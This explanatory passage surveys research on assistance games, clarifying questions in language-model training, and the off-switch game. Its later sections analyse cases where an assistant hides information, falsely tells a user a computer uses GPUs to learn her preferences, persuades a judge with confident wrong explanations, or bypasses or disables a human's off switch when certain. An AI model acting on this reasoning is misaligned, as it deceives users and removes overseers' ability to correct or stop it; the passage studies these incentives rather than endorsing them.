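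For the same reason, empowerment gives an assistant little incentive to finish a specific job. In the earlier pie example, a bare crust can still become any of three pies, so Alice's empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Adding a filling reduces this to zero, so a robot that only maximizes empowerment would leave the crust bare even if it were 95 per cent sure that she wanted apple. It could still have a reason to obey her when she asks for a filling, because her words then determine the pie. But mutual information measures how much her request affects the pie, not whether she gets what she asked for, so a robot that always made blueberry when she said apple, cherry when she said blueberry and apple when she said cherry would also score 1.58 bits.

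Du and colleagues accept much of this. They say that goal inference is better when the assistant can infer the goal accurately, and they propose combining it with empowerment. Myers and colleagues respond by taking the person's actual behaviour into account, so that the assistant favours outcomes people tend to pursue over those that are merely possible. Ellis and colleagues intend the assistant to leave some of the job unfinished, because they think the programmer should make the important decisions. They regard empowerment as a special case of an assistance game in which it stands in for the person's unknown reward. How well that works depends on how closely empowerment matches the reward.

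*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a different measure, based on people's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. It still avoids inferring the actual goal, on the grounds that people's goals change and that their behaviour may not be enough to identify them.

Giving one person more options can also leave someone else with fewer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) adds a bystander to grids with movable boxes and trains the assistant to maximize only the user's effective empowerment. Depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment than with a reference assistant in 27 to 96 per cent of the randomly generated grids. These percentages count any loss, however small, so they don't measure how serious the problem is. The rate also varied greatly with the assistant's objective on the same grids.

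### A score that needs no inference

A helper that can't tell one goal from another is a useful baseline for one that tries to. If the two score the same, their scores are no evidence that the second helper inferred anything. In Du and colleagues' grid, the assistant that knew the goal, the one that inferred it from two squares and the one that maximized empowerment all succeeded every time. The success rate therefore can't show whether inference helped, but the number of steps can. From the centre, the empowerment assistant needed 4.8 steps and the one told the goal needed 1.91, so knowing the goal saved 2.89 steps. The assistant that inferred the goal needed 2.57 steps, achieving 77 per cent of that saving.

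The goal-blind helper has to be good, though. In Cramped Room, reward inference scored 34 points more than *AvE* but 30 points less than random moves, so its lead over *AvE* doesn't show that inferring the reward helped. The helper must also be blind to clues about the goal, which rules out the Lunar Lander copilot and the coding assistant, since both respond to what the user has entered. In MBAG, some jobs, such as digging out a foundation, need little knowledge of the house. An assistant's share of the building would be easier to interpret if it were compared with the share of a helper that did only those jobs.

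## Language models and users with unstated goals

The person in MBAG can't tell the assistant anything. People who use a chatbot can say whatever they like, but they often leave out something that matters, and the assistant has to decide whether to ask for it. Laidlaw and colleagues end their paper with a sketch of how to train a language model for this situation as an assistance game. The parts correspond as follows:

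| Assistance game | Conversation |
|---|---|
| Action | A message from the user or the assistant |
| State | All the messages so far |
| Goal, θ | A description of the task, or a set of tests that the finished program must pass |
| Human model | A language model that plays a user with this task, perhaps after fine-tuning on real chats |
| Reward | Another language model's verdict on whether the assistant completed the task, or the test results |

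Each conversation starts with a new task from a large collection, and the two players take turns until the user ends the conversation. Laidlaw and colleagues present this as future work and report no experiments with it.

They expect two benefits. First, a question that looks unhelpful by itself can still be rewarded if it helps later, because the reward depends on how the whole conversation turns out. Second, the assistant would have less reason to deceive the user. If it tricked the simulated user into thinking the task was done, it would still get a low reward, because the judge compares the result with the task description. If a coding assistant is graded partly on tests that the user can't see, it has a reason to look for bugs that the user would never notice.

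### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a user writes, "Write a function that removes duplicate customers from a list." Duplicates might be entries with the same email address or entries with the same name. The assistant assigns the email reading a probability p of at least 0.5. The right program is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and asking a question subtracts c for the user's time and patience.

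Guessing is worth p and asking is worth 1 − c, so the assistant should ask when p < 1 − c. If c is 0.1, it should ask whenever p is below 0.9.

A wrong guess often does less harm than this, because the user can point out the mistake and get a corrected program. If a correction lowers the payoff by r, guessing has an expected payoff of 1 − (1 − p)r, and the assistant should ask when p < 1 − c/r. With r = 0.3, the threshold falls from 0.9 to about 0.67. If r is below 0.2, the assistant should never ask. A good assistant will therefore ask more questions before a long piece of work than before a short one.

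These thresholds assume that the user answers correctly. Suppose real users misunderstand the question 15 per cent of the time. In the original version, without corrections, asking is then worth 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75. An assistant trained with a simulated user who always answers correctly would still ask whenever p is below 0.9. It would therefore ask when it should guess if p is between 0.75 and 0.9.

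An imperfect judge has the opposite effect. If it accepts the wrong program with probability f, guessing earns an expected reward of p + (1 − p)f, and asking is better only when p < 1 − c/(1 − f). Raising f from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers this threshold from 0.8 to 0.5, and the assistant then never asks. The assistant also earns more from anything that raises f, such as a confident explanation of why the wrong program is right. So the argument against deception depends on the judge's ability to recognize a bad result as well as its knowledge of the goal.

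Persuasive wording can't change a test's result, but tests check only the cases they include. Suppose every pair of duplicates in the tests shares both a name and an email address, and no other customers share either. A program that matches customers by name and one that matches them by email address will both pass, so the assistant has no reason to ask which one the user wants.

### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

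Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a language model in much this way. Their simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, wants help with an article, a coding problem or a mathematics problem that the assistant can't see in full. To score a reply m, the training program simulates how the conversation might continue and averages the results:

score(m) = E[ R*(whole conversation; goal) ].

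The reward R* is a measure of task success plus another language model's rating of how interactive the conversation was, minus a penalty for the conversation's length. Looking two turns ahead was usually a good compromise between quality and the amount of computation required.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model assumes that the user wants everything in lower case and common words removed. The trained model first asks about these choices, then writes a program that passes all the tests. A judge that scored single replies for helpfulness rated the original model's reply higher, but the multi-turn score was much higher for the trained model's questions.

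Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The version in the last column trained with online DPO (direct preference optimization), which makes the better-scoring of two replies more likely:

| Task and measure | Original model | Original model, told to ask questions | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article, similarity to the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code, tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
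| Mathematics, correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The paper's headline 18.5 per cent gain in task performance is an average of relative gains over the middle column. The absolute gains are two to four points. Wu and colleagues also report a 46.3 per cent gain in interactivity, but they had rewarded the model for interactivity in training. It is therefore hard to tell whether the model asks questions because it needs the answers, as Laidlaw and colleagues predict, or because it was rewarded for lively conversations.

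A test on a different kind of task helps to separate these explanations. Wu and colleagues gave the models questions about short texts, some of them ambiguous and some clear. Subtracting the direct answers to clear questions from 100 per cent gives the last column:

| Model | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Asks when the question is clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.3% | 9.6% |
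| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 52.8% | 27.7% |

Training roughly tripled the model's rate of questions in both columns, but only slightly improved its ability to distinguish when a question was needed. GPT-4o was more selective, with a far lower rate of questions.

Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with the trained model than with the original, and people finished 10.4 per cent sooner. They took longest with the model that had only been told to ask questions, which kept repeating itself. Some users of the trained model also complained that it asked for information they had already given.

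### Letting the critic see the answer

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the version of the game with hidden tests. It introduces ColBench, a set of tasks in which an assistant writes a Python function or designs a web page with a simulated user. In the programming tasks, the assistant gets a short description that leaves out many details. The simulated user sees a reference program and answers questions about it in words. After at most ten rounds, the assistant submits a function and receives a reward of 1 if the function passes all ten hidden tests, and 0 otherwise. In the web tasks, the user compares the assistant's page with a reference page and describes the differences.

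A single reward at the end doesn't show which question helped. SWEET-RL deals with this in two stages:

1. Train a critic, a second language model that scores each turn. It learns from pairs of recorded conversations about the same task, one of which ended with a better result, and it sees the reference program.
2. Have the assistant suggest 16 possible messages at each turn, and use the critic to rank them. DPO then makes messages from the top half more likely and messages from the bottom half less likely. The assistant sees only the conversation.

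AssistanceZero uses the hidden goal to train a predictor, while SWEET-RL uses it to score actions. These are the shares of programming tasks in which the function passed all ten tests:

| Model | Writes the function straight away | Can talk to the user first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.9% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 16.2% | 40.4% |
| o1-mini | 13.1% | 30.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO on whole conversations | – | 34.4% |
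| Llama-3.1-8B, SWEET-RL | – | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SWEET-RL with a critic that can't see the reference | – | 31.2% |

Every untrained model succeeded more than twice as often when it could converse with the user, so the missing details matter. SWEET-RL trained a small model to match GPT-4o, and showing the critic the reference program added more than nine points to the model's score. The comparison doesn't include PPO because PPO needs new conversations, and all the methods compared learned from 15,000 recorded ones.

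However, ranking messages with knowledge of the answer could teach the assistant to guess when asking would be better. In the example of the duplicate customers, suppose p is 0.6 and asking a question lowers the score by 0.1. A critic given the answer scores a correct guess at 1, a question at 0.9 and a wrong guess at 0. Guessing "email" scores only 0.6 on average, but the critic ranks it above the question in 60 per cent of conversations. DPO uses only the order, so it doesn't account for a wrong guess scoring 0.9 below the question while a correct one scores only 0.1 above it.

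ColBench doesn't penalize questions within the ten rounds, which reduces this risk but also limits what the benchmark can measure. Every request leaves something out, so an assistant loses nothing by always asking. A high score shows that the assistant can get the missing details and use them, but not that it knows when to stop asking.

Zhou and colleagues also had a language model judge each turn without training it for the task. It too had access to the reference program, but length and formatting easily swayed its judgments of whether a message helped. This shows that a judge with access to the goal can still reward the wrong thing, though this judge was only Llama-3.1-8B, and a stronger one might do better.

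### Preferences that people only hint at

In *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a simulated user is planning a trip and has preferences about things such as flights, hotels and restaurants. The user reveals these preferences indirectly, and only when the assistant asks about the right subject or the conversation has made no progress for several turns. For example, a user who wants a direct flight says that their schedule is always packed. The assistant can also search a database of travel options. For each part of the trip, the assistant gets 1 point for choosing the best option, 0.8 for choosing another that fits all the preferences, and 0 for any other choice.

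When allowed only one choice for each part of the trip, GPT-4o scored 0.33, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.32 and Claude 4 Sonnet 0.31. They uncovered between 27 and 34 per cent of the users' preferences. The dataset summary appears to list one best option for each part of a trip, three other correct ones and ten wrong ones, plus some that don't match the search. If so, picking at random from the 14 that match the search would score about 0.24, so these models did only a little better than chance.

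GPT-4o's score rose to 0.71 when it could suggest several options and was scored only on the best one, although it uncovered 15 per cent of the preferences. It could score well by covering many possibilities, but the user would then have to find the right one.

Qian and colleagues used UserBench only to evaluate existing models, but set aside 2,651 scenarios for training. Their next paper, *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), adapts the travel task and adds seven other environments. In one, the assistant has to guess what the user is thinking of, and in another it has to work out a hidden rule about numbers. The assistant trains in five of the environments and encounters the other three only in the final test.

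The assistant first learns to imitate conversations produced by GPT-4o. It is then trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that runs eight conversations for the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The version that worked best gives more weight to rewards early in the conversation, which encourages the assistant not to waste turns.

The trained Qwen3-8B averaged 0.565 over the eight environments, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.470 and GPT-4o at 0.445. But travel planning makes up 471 of the 1,010 test tasks, and the model had trained on that kind of task. Without them, the averages work out at about 0.56 for the trained model and 0.58 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Comparing the smaller Qwen3-4B before and after training shows the same pattern:

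| Environment | Used in training? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | Yes | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Hidden number rule | Yes | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Guessing what the user is thinking of | No | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Finding out what the user intends | No | 1.74 | 1.81 |
| Answering questions with web search | No | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Most of the improvement came in familiar kinds of task. The average also includes a task that rewards the model for changing the user's mind about a claim rather than for helping the user.

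The trained models did better when real people replaced the simulated user in two of the games. In the guessing game, the 8B model's score rose from 0.56 to 0.78. The simulated user mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people treated the game as a joint effort and gave hints. Real users can therefore be easier to work with than simulated ones, at least when they enjoy the task.

### Training with a more realistic user

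Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the simulated user affects the assistant trained with it. They trained several copies of the same small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with the same algorithm and judges, and changed only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a person. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. In both cases, the simulated user and the judges knew what the user wanted, but the assistant did not, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' proposal.

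The scores below are the judges' ratings out of 100. In the last column, 283 people compared the assistants while writing with them:

| Assistant trained with | Score with the role-played user | Score with the fine-tuned user | Chosen by people over the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (untrained) | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Role-played user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

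The assistant trained with the role-played user gained 20 points with that user and 12 with the fine-tuned user, but people liked it no better than the untrained assistant. A more realistic simulator can therefore rank assistants in the right order and still exaggerate how much they have improved.

Using a larger model to play the user made no significant difference to the assistant, but using a larger fine-tuned simulator produced a better one. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger language model writes more fluently without behaving more like a person. Similarly, the human models in MBAG that built best were poor imitations of people.

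Wu and colleagues also used a role-played user, and their assistant did help people. The two studies differ in the model, the reward and how people rated the results, so they don't directly contradict each other. Role-playing can be enough for some training methods, but Suh and colleagues' result means that a high score with a role-played user is weak evidence that an assistant will help real users.

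### Rewarding the question itself

In an assistance game, good questions should follow from the reward for the finished task. Some newer methods reward them directly. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, report that models with instructions to ask either question every request or ask vaguely. Their method, CIGAsk, rewards a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer y:

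gain = log P(y | conversation with the reply) − log P(y | conversation without it).

A separate model that doesn't change during training supplies the probabilities. If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.6 to 0.95, the gain is about 0.46, and it is zero if the reply adds nothing. A second reward teaches the model being trained when to ask, using a label that marks each request as ambiguous or clear. The two rewards give much more frequent feedback than a single reward at the end, but somebody has to supply the correct answers and the labels.

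Asking more questions doesn't always lead to better work. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trains a model to question a simulated user before a coding agent starts on a software task. The trained model reached 36.8 per cent, about the same as GPT-5, while asking an average of 3.0 questions compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions rose, because irrelevant answers cancelled out the benefit of useful ones. The method therefore favours questions that are relevant to the task and that the user can answer.

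### When nobody can list the goals

All these training tasks fix the goal before the conversation starts. A real user may begin by asking for cake ingredients, decide on a vanilla cake for twelve, and then remember that one guest can't have dairy. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* calls this an open-universe assistance game. The game replaces the single goal θ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink or change at every step, and the reward is the number of current goals the assistant has satisfied.

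This definition creates a new problem, because the assistant's messages can influence what the user wants. With a fixed goal, the assistant gets no reward for persuading the user to want something else, but in the open-universe version it could raise its score by persuading the user to add ten easy requests.

Exact planning is out of the question, since any sentence could be a goal. The proposed method, GOOD, uses existing language models without training them further. After each round of conversation, it does the following:

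1. One language model suggests new sets of goals and revises the old ones.
2. It removes sets that have become unlikely or that the assistant has already satisfied.
3. It compares the remaining sets in pairs, asking each time which is likelier given the conversation. The winner gains two points for wins and the loser two for losses. If both seem equally likely, each gains a win, and if both seem equally unlikely, each gains a loss.
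4. It passes on the sets with a high and reliable share of wins to a model that chooses the next action, and marks the uncertain ones as possible subjects for questions.

A set with 8 points for wins and 2 for losses scores 0.8. This score isn't the Bayesian probability of the goal, because several sets can each score 0.8.

In a test with 30 multiple-choice questions, the comparisons identified the right goal every time when it was among 20 candidates. Models asked directly for the most likely goal, or for a probability for each one, were right 56 to 63 per cent of the time. But when GOOD had to generate ten candidates itself, it was right only 33 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a model that simply answered the question (37 per cent). These tests used GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini. Ranking goals seems much easier than generating the right one. Incomplete lists of goals caused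 the same weakness on Du and colleagues' grid.

GOOD was also tested as a complete assistant for grocery shopping, household robotics and coding. In each domain, at least one of its configurations matched or beat models that used the whole conversation or a summary of it, at a slightly higher cost. However, picking the best of several configurations favours GOOD, and language models both played the users and awarded the scores. In a small check, people's ratings agreed closely with the language model's on shopping and fairly closely on robotics. GOOD also scored much higher for how easily its actions could be traced to its goals, but that measure penalizes any system that doesn't write its goals down.

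### Do newer models ask?

The most direct recent figures come from *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which gave three models incomplete tasks in a simulated company. Each model worked through 100 sessions and could put questions to the user at any time:

| Model | Sessions with at least one question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
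| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

Even the model that asked most often asked no questions in nearly half of the sessions. When it did ask, it had usually already done a lot of work. Waiting can be sensible if the agent first checks whether the files contain the answer, but wasteful if it has been building on a wrong assumption. All three models were several months old when the paper appeared, and newer ones may behave differently.

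An agent that doesn't ask may still have noticed that something is missing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies agents that search the web and write long reports, distinguishes between asking a question, stating an assumption and going ahead, and showing no sign of having noticed. Stating an assumption can be the best choice when mistakes are easy to fix. In the example of the duplicate customers, a note such as "I treated entries with the same email address as duplicates" might halve the penalty for a correction from 0.3 to 0.15. If the penalty for a question is still 0.1, the assistant should always guess.

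The software around a model can also matter, for instance by making it easy or hard for the model to ask the user questions. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares agents on incomplete tasks across both models and harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools.

None of these tests is much like MBAG, where Laidlaw and colleagues tested purpose-built networks rather than general language models. A closer equivalent for language models is τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which the user and the agent both have tools and can change the same system. *EAU* (2026) presents a newer method for training assistants with simulated users and evaluates it on τ²-bench, ColBench and the UserRL environments. In τ²-bench, the agent sometimes has to talk the user through a step it can't do itself. But the user can explain what they want in words, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the agent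 could infer the user's goal by watching them.

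## Hidden facts, correction and what a high score does not show

Most tests of assistance, including MBAG, hide only the goal. When someone works with a software agent, other facts are hidden too. The agent may have read log files and web pages that the user will never open, while the user knows things about their computer, budget or colleagues that the agent can't look up. The agent can then change what the user gets to see, which an assistant in MBAG can't do.

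### A game with two partial views

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, keep the states, actions, goals and shared reward of the ordinary assistance game and add two things:

- a set of possible observations for each player, Ω_H and Ω_A;
- a rule O(o_H, o_A | s′, a_H, a_A), which gives the probability of each pair of observations after both players have acted.

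Only the human knows θ, as before, but each player's policy now depends on that player's own observations and actions, and neither player knows exactly what the other has seen. Finding the best pair of policies is NEXP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and is probably larger. The game would become a POMDP again if the players told each other everything. It also becomes one if the human's policy is fixed, but the hidden state must then include what the human has seen so far.

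An assistant's action interferes with the human's observations if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the reward but given the human strictly more information. One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second by adding noise to the first, without knowing the true state.

In some games, the best assistant never interferes with what the human sees. In one example, an assistant tries to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips, on a machine that doesn't record error messages. The installation works half the time. The human can then do nothing, which is worth 0, or run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without error messages, the experiment is worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 on average, so the human does nothing. If the assistant first turns the messages on, the human runs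 the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns the messages on, even though they reveal its own failures. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which training on human feedback gave a system a reason to hide error messages. They prove that an assistant never needs to interfere in optimal play if it knows nothing the human doesn't know.

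### Three reasons to hide something

The assistant often knows more than the human. Suppose the human asks for a list of the available CUDA versions, and only the assistant can see which work with the other software on the machine. It can't send a message, but it can remove entries from the list. If five versions are available and two are compatible, a human who sees the full list picks a working one 40 per cent of the time. If the assistant removes the three incompatible ones, the human always picks a working one.

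Removing an entry counts as interference because a reader learns less from a shorter list than from the full one. But a human who knows the assistant's rule learns more from the shorter list, since every version on it works. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids this wider kind of interference. The assistant also doesn't need to remove entries if it can send any message, but in practice messages take time to read and people misunderstand them.

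An assistant may also hide a fact to find out what the human wants. In another example, the human picks one of two computers for a job, and the assistant later picks one for her. She cares a lot about whether a computer uses graphics chips (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and slightly about which company made the processor. Both of today's computers use CPUs, so her choice shows only which brand she prefers. The right brand is worth 1 today, and the right type is worth 10 later. If she is equally likely to prefer either type, an honest assistant has to guess the type later and earns 1 + 5 = 6 on average. If the assistant falsely says that one of today's computers uses GPUs, her choice shows which type she prefers. She then gets her favourite brand only half the time, but the average total rises to 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

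This reason no longer applies if she can tell the assistant her preference, or if the two have agreed on a code in which her choice of machine stands for a type. Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. That defence is weak in this example, because the interference works only if she takes the description at face value, and real users rarely know an assistant's policy.

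The remaining reason is that people make mistakes. Someone has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. With the summary, the better setting is worth 4 on average. For a noisily rational person with β = 1, the results are:

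| What the person reads | Chance of choosing the better setting | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, difference of 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual, difference of 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Manual, overall | 86.5% | 3.86 |
| Summary | 98.2% | 3.93 |

The manual makes some decisions look unimportant, and the modelled person is careless with those. The summary's advantage is small and depends on β, which measures how reliable the person is. With β = 0.5, the manual is worth 3.71 and the summary only 3.52, so an assistant that misjudges the person's reliability will hide the wrong things.

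### An experiment with five products

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which a human picks one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees only the first number of each product, and the assistant sees the second number for some of them. The assistant can hide products, and the human then picks from the rest. The human's choice is noisy, but they are more likely to pick products they expect to be worth more.

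They ran 30,000 trials for each setting. For an assistant that sees two of the second numbers, the extreme cases can also be worked out exactly:

| Products hidden | Human picks at random | Human always picks the best-looking product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

If the human picks at random, the assistant should hide four products, which makes the choice for them. If the human is reliable, the assistant should hide only the product it considers worst, because hiding more keeps the human from using what they know. In the simulations, an assistant with no private information did worse with each additional product it hid, while an assistant that saw more numbers had reason to hide more.

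The experiment involved no real people, and its simulated human doesn't consider why a product is missing. But it does show that the shared reward can't reveal whether an assistant hides things. Ranking assistants by reward would put the one that hides one product (1.35) above the one that hides nothing (1.33), and some users would object to that. The same problem arose with the assistant rewarded only for its own blocks, whose score could have risen because it got in the human's way.

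### Why uncertainty can make a machine accept correction

A person who can't check everything an assistant does may at least want to be able to stop it. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to prevent a person from stopping it, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue that a machine that is unsure of the goal can have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

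In their game, a robot is considering an action worth U to the human, who knows U. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. If π(U) is the probability that the human lets it go ahead, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[ π(U) · U ] − max( E[U], 0 ).

Suppose a robot can book a non-refundable flight for a person. The booking is worth 10 if the person wants it and −10 if not, and the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the person wanting it. Booking at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the robot waits, a person who never makes mistakes will allow a good booking and switch the robot off to stop a bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The incentive to wait is therefore 6 − 2 = 4. Allowing the person to switch it off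 raises the robot's expected value because this happens only when the booking would have been bad.

Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10e, which beats booking at once if e is below 0.4. The table shows how this limit changes as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's probability that the booking is good | Book at once | Wait for a person who makes no mistakes | Error rate at which waiting stops being better |
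|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

With these equal stakes, the robot should wait exactly when the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong. A robot that is certain it is right gains nothing from waiting, so it bypasses anyone who might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a different model, where a robot facing an imperfect human keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain.

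A robot is sometimes right to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a robot that is certain behaves the same way whether it is right or wrong. Making it very unsure of everything doesn't solve this, because it then does less useful work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

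They also point out that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. If the robot could read the person's email to learn whether they want the flight, it might disable the switch, read the email and then decide. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI system may not value learning and may not learn what people actually prefer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by Thornley that does not rely on uncertainty about the goal. He would build an agent with incomplete preferences, so that it is neutral between a longer and a shorter run.

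### When the human doesn't know what the robot knows

The argument assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, an assistant has some code for deleting a person's files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code is written for the older version (legacy) or the newer one (modern). All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

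| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. On average, the code is worth −1 on version 1.0, so the person refuses, and 2 on version 2.0, so the person agrees. The average over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The best pair of policies has a higher average. The assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks first only when the code is modern. The person still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, so the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant bypasses a perfectly rational person half the time, although both want the same thing and there is no uncertainty about what the person wants. Legacy code can run without a check because it does little harm on the wrong version. The person also no longer has to allow for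 legacy code when answering, because the assistant asks only about modern code.

If either player knows everything the other does, that player can make the decision. An assistant that could tell the person the type of code could therefore always defer, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information can also make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the best assistant always waits when the person sees only the first digit of the version number. When the person sees the whole number, the average value rises from 1 to 1.33, but the best assistant runs one of the two types of code without asking. More communication can have the same effect. In one of their constructions, the assistant goes from always waiting to almost never waiting when a single extra message is allowed.

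These policies are optimal, so the human loses nothing as measured by the game's payoffs. But those payoffs may leave out part of what people care about, such as being asked. Garber and colleagues chose their examples to prove that such cases exist, and say they don't know how common these cases are in practice. The game also lasts only one round and doesn't penalize asking permission, whereas a person who has to approve every command soon stops reading them.

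### What training can't settle

All these results describe an assistant that is uncertain about what people want and acts on that uncertainty. Shah likes assistance games as a framework, but he doubts that scaling up deep learning would produce such an assistant. He thinks of training as a search through a huge number of possible programs for one that performs well, and the program it finds is the intelligent part. The safety benefits in the theory depend on this program itself keeping track of what people might want and narrowing the possibilities by watching them. But training constrains only its behavior on the training inputs. Many programs behave the same way on those inputs, and some of them keep no uncertainty about what people want. Shah says he would be keener to work on assistance games if advanced AI looked likely to come from explicit planning or search.

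AssistanceZero partly addresses this, because it uses the goal head's predictions when it plans by search. But it did just as well without the search at test time, and its score doesn't show whether the policy head relies on anything like a belief or on many habits that suit the training houses.

One reply is that the framework was never meant as a training method. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast about existential risk from AI, Hadfield-Menell called assistance games primarily an analytical tool. He said that designing current systems as solutions to such games would not by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk, because the available methods for tracking uncertainty aren't good enough. The games can show how a system should treat people once it is in use, and where it is likely to fail. Shah largely agrees. He finds the framework useful for thinking about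 deployment but less clear as a guide to training, when there is often no human in the loop.

This reply describes how a trained network should behave but doesn't yet give a way to tell whether it does. Three kinds of evidence would help.

The most obvious test is to give the person a new goal. Suppose every wall in training is level. An assistant could learn to break the rest of the top row whenever a person breaks one block in it. On level walls, this habit works as well as a belief about what the person wants. If the person wants a battlement, where every other block in the top row is missing, an assistant with only the habit clears the whole row, and does so again each time the person rebuilds the row and breaks another block. An assistant with a belief might make the same mistake once, but should learn from the blocks that the person puts back. Failure is hard to interpret, because an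 assistant with a real belief would also fail if it gave battlements almost no probability. Success after a few corrections is stronger evidence that the assistant has a belief.

Contradictory signals can distinguish programs that add up evidence from programs that react only to the latest action. In the earlier example, people stack a block with probability 0.8 if they want a tower and 0.3 if they want a wall. Suppose they otherwise place the block at the side. If the probability of a tower starts at 0.5, it should be 0.43 after one stacked block and then one at the side, and 0.97 after five stacked blocks and then one at the side. A program that follows only the last action will do the same thing in both cases, while one that keeps a running belief about the goal should keep building the tower in the second.

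The most direct evidence would come from a probe, a small model trained to read the probability of each goal from the network's internal activity. A successful probe doesn't prove much by itself. Even an untrained memory can preserve the past, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, so the probe might calculate those probabilities from a record that the network never uses to infer the goal. A better experiment would edit the part of the memory that the probe reads so that it encodes "wall" instead of "tower", then check whether the assistant starts building a wall.

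### If there is no fixed goal to find

The assistance game also assumes that the person has a reward function. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that people don't have one. He gives three reasons. People's choices don't settle what they ought to choose, since the same choice may come from a deep conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding. Values such as liberty and equality have no common scale. And a capable system changes the world in which people formed their values, so "consent" may mean something different once people have grown attached to the assistant that asks for it.

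The second point conflicts most directly with the mathematics, because a reward function gives every outcome a number, so any two outcomes are either equal or one is better. Suppose someone is choosing between two jobs, one with more freedom and one that does more good, and finds neither better. If the jobs were equal, an extra £100 a year for the first would make it the better choice. Many people would still find neither better, and no single set of numbers can represent that.

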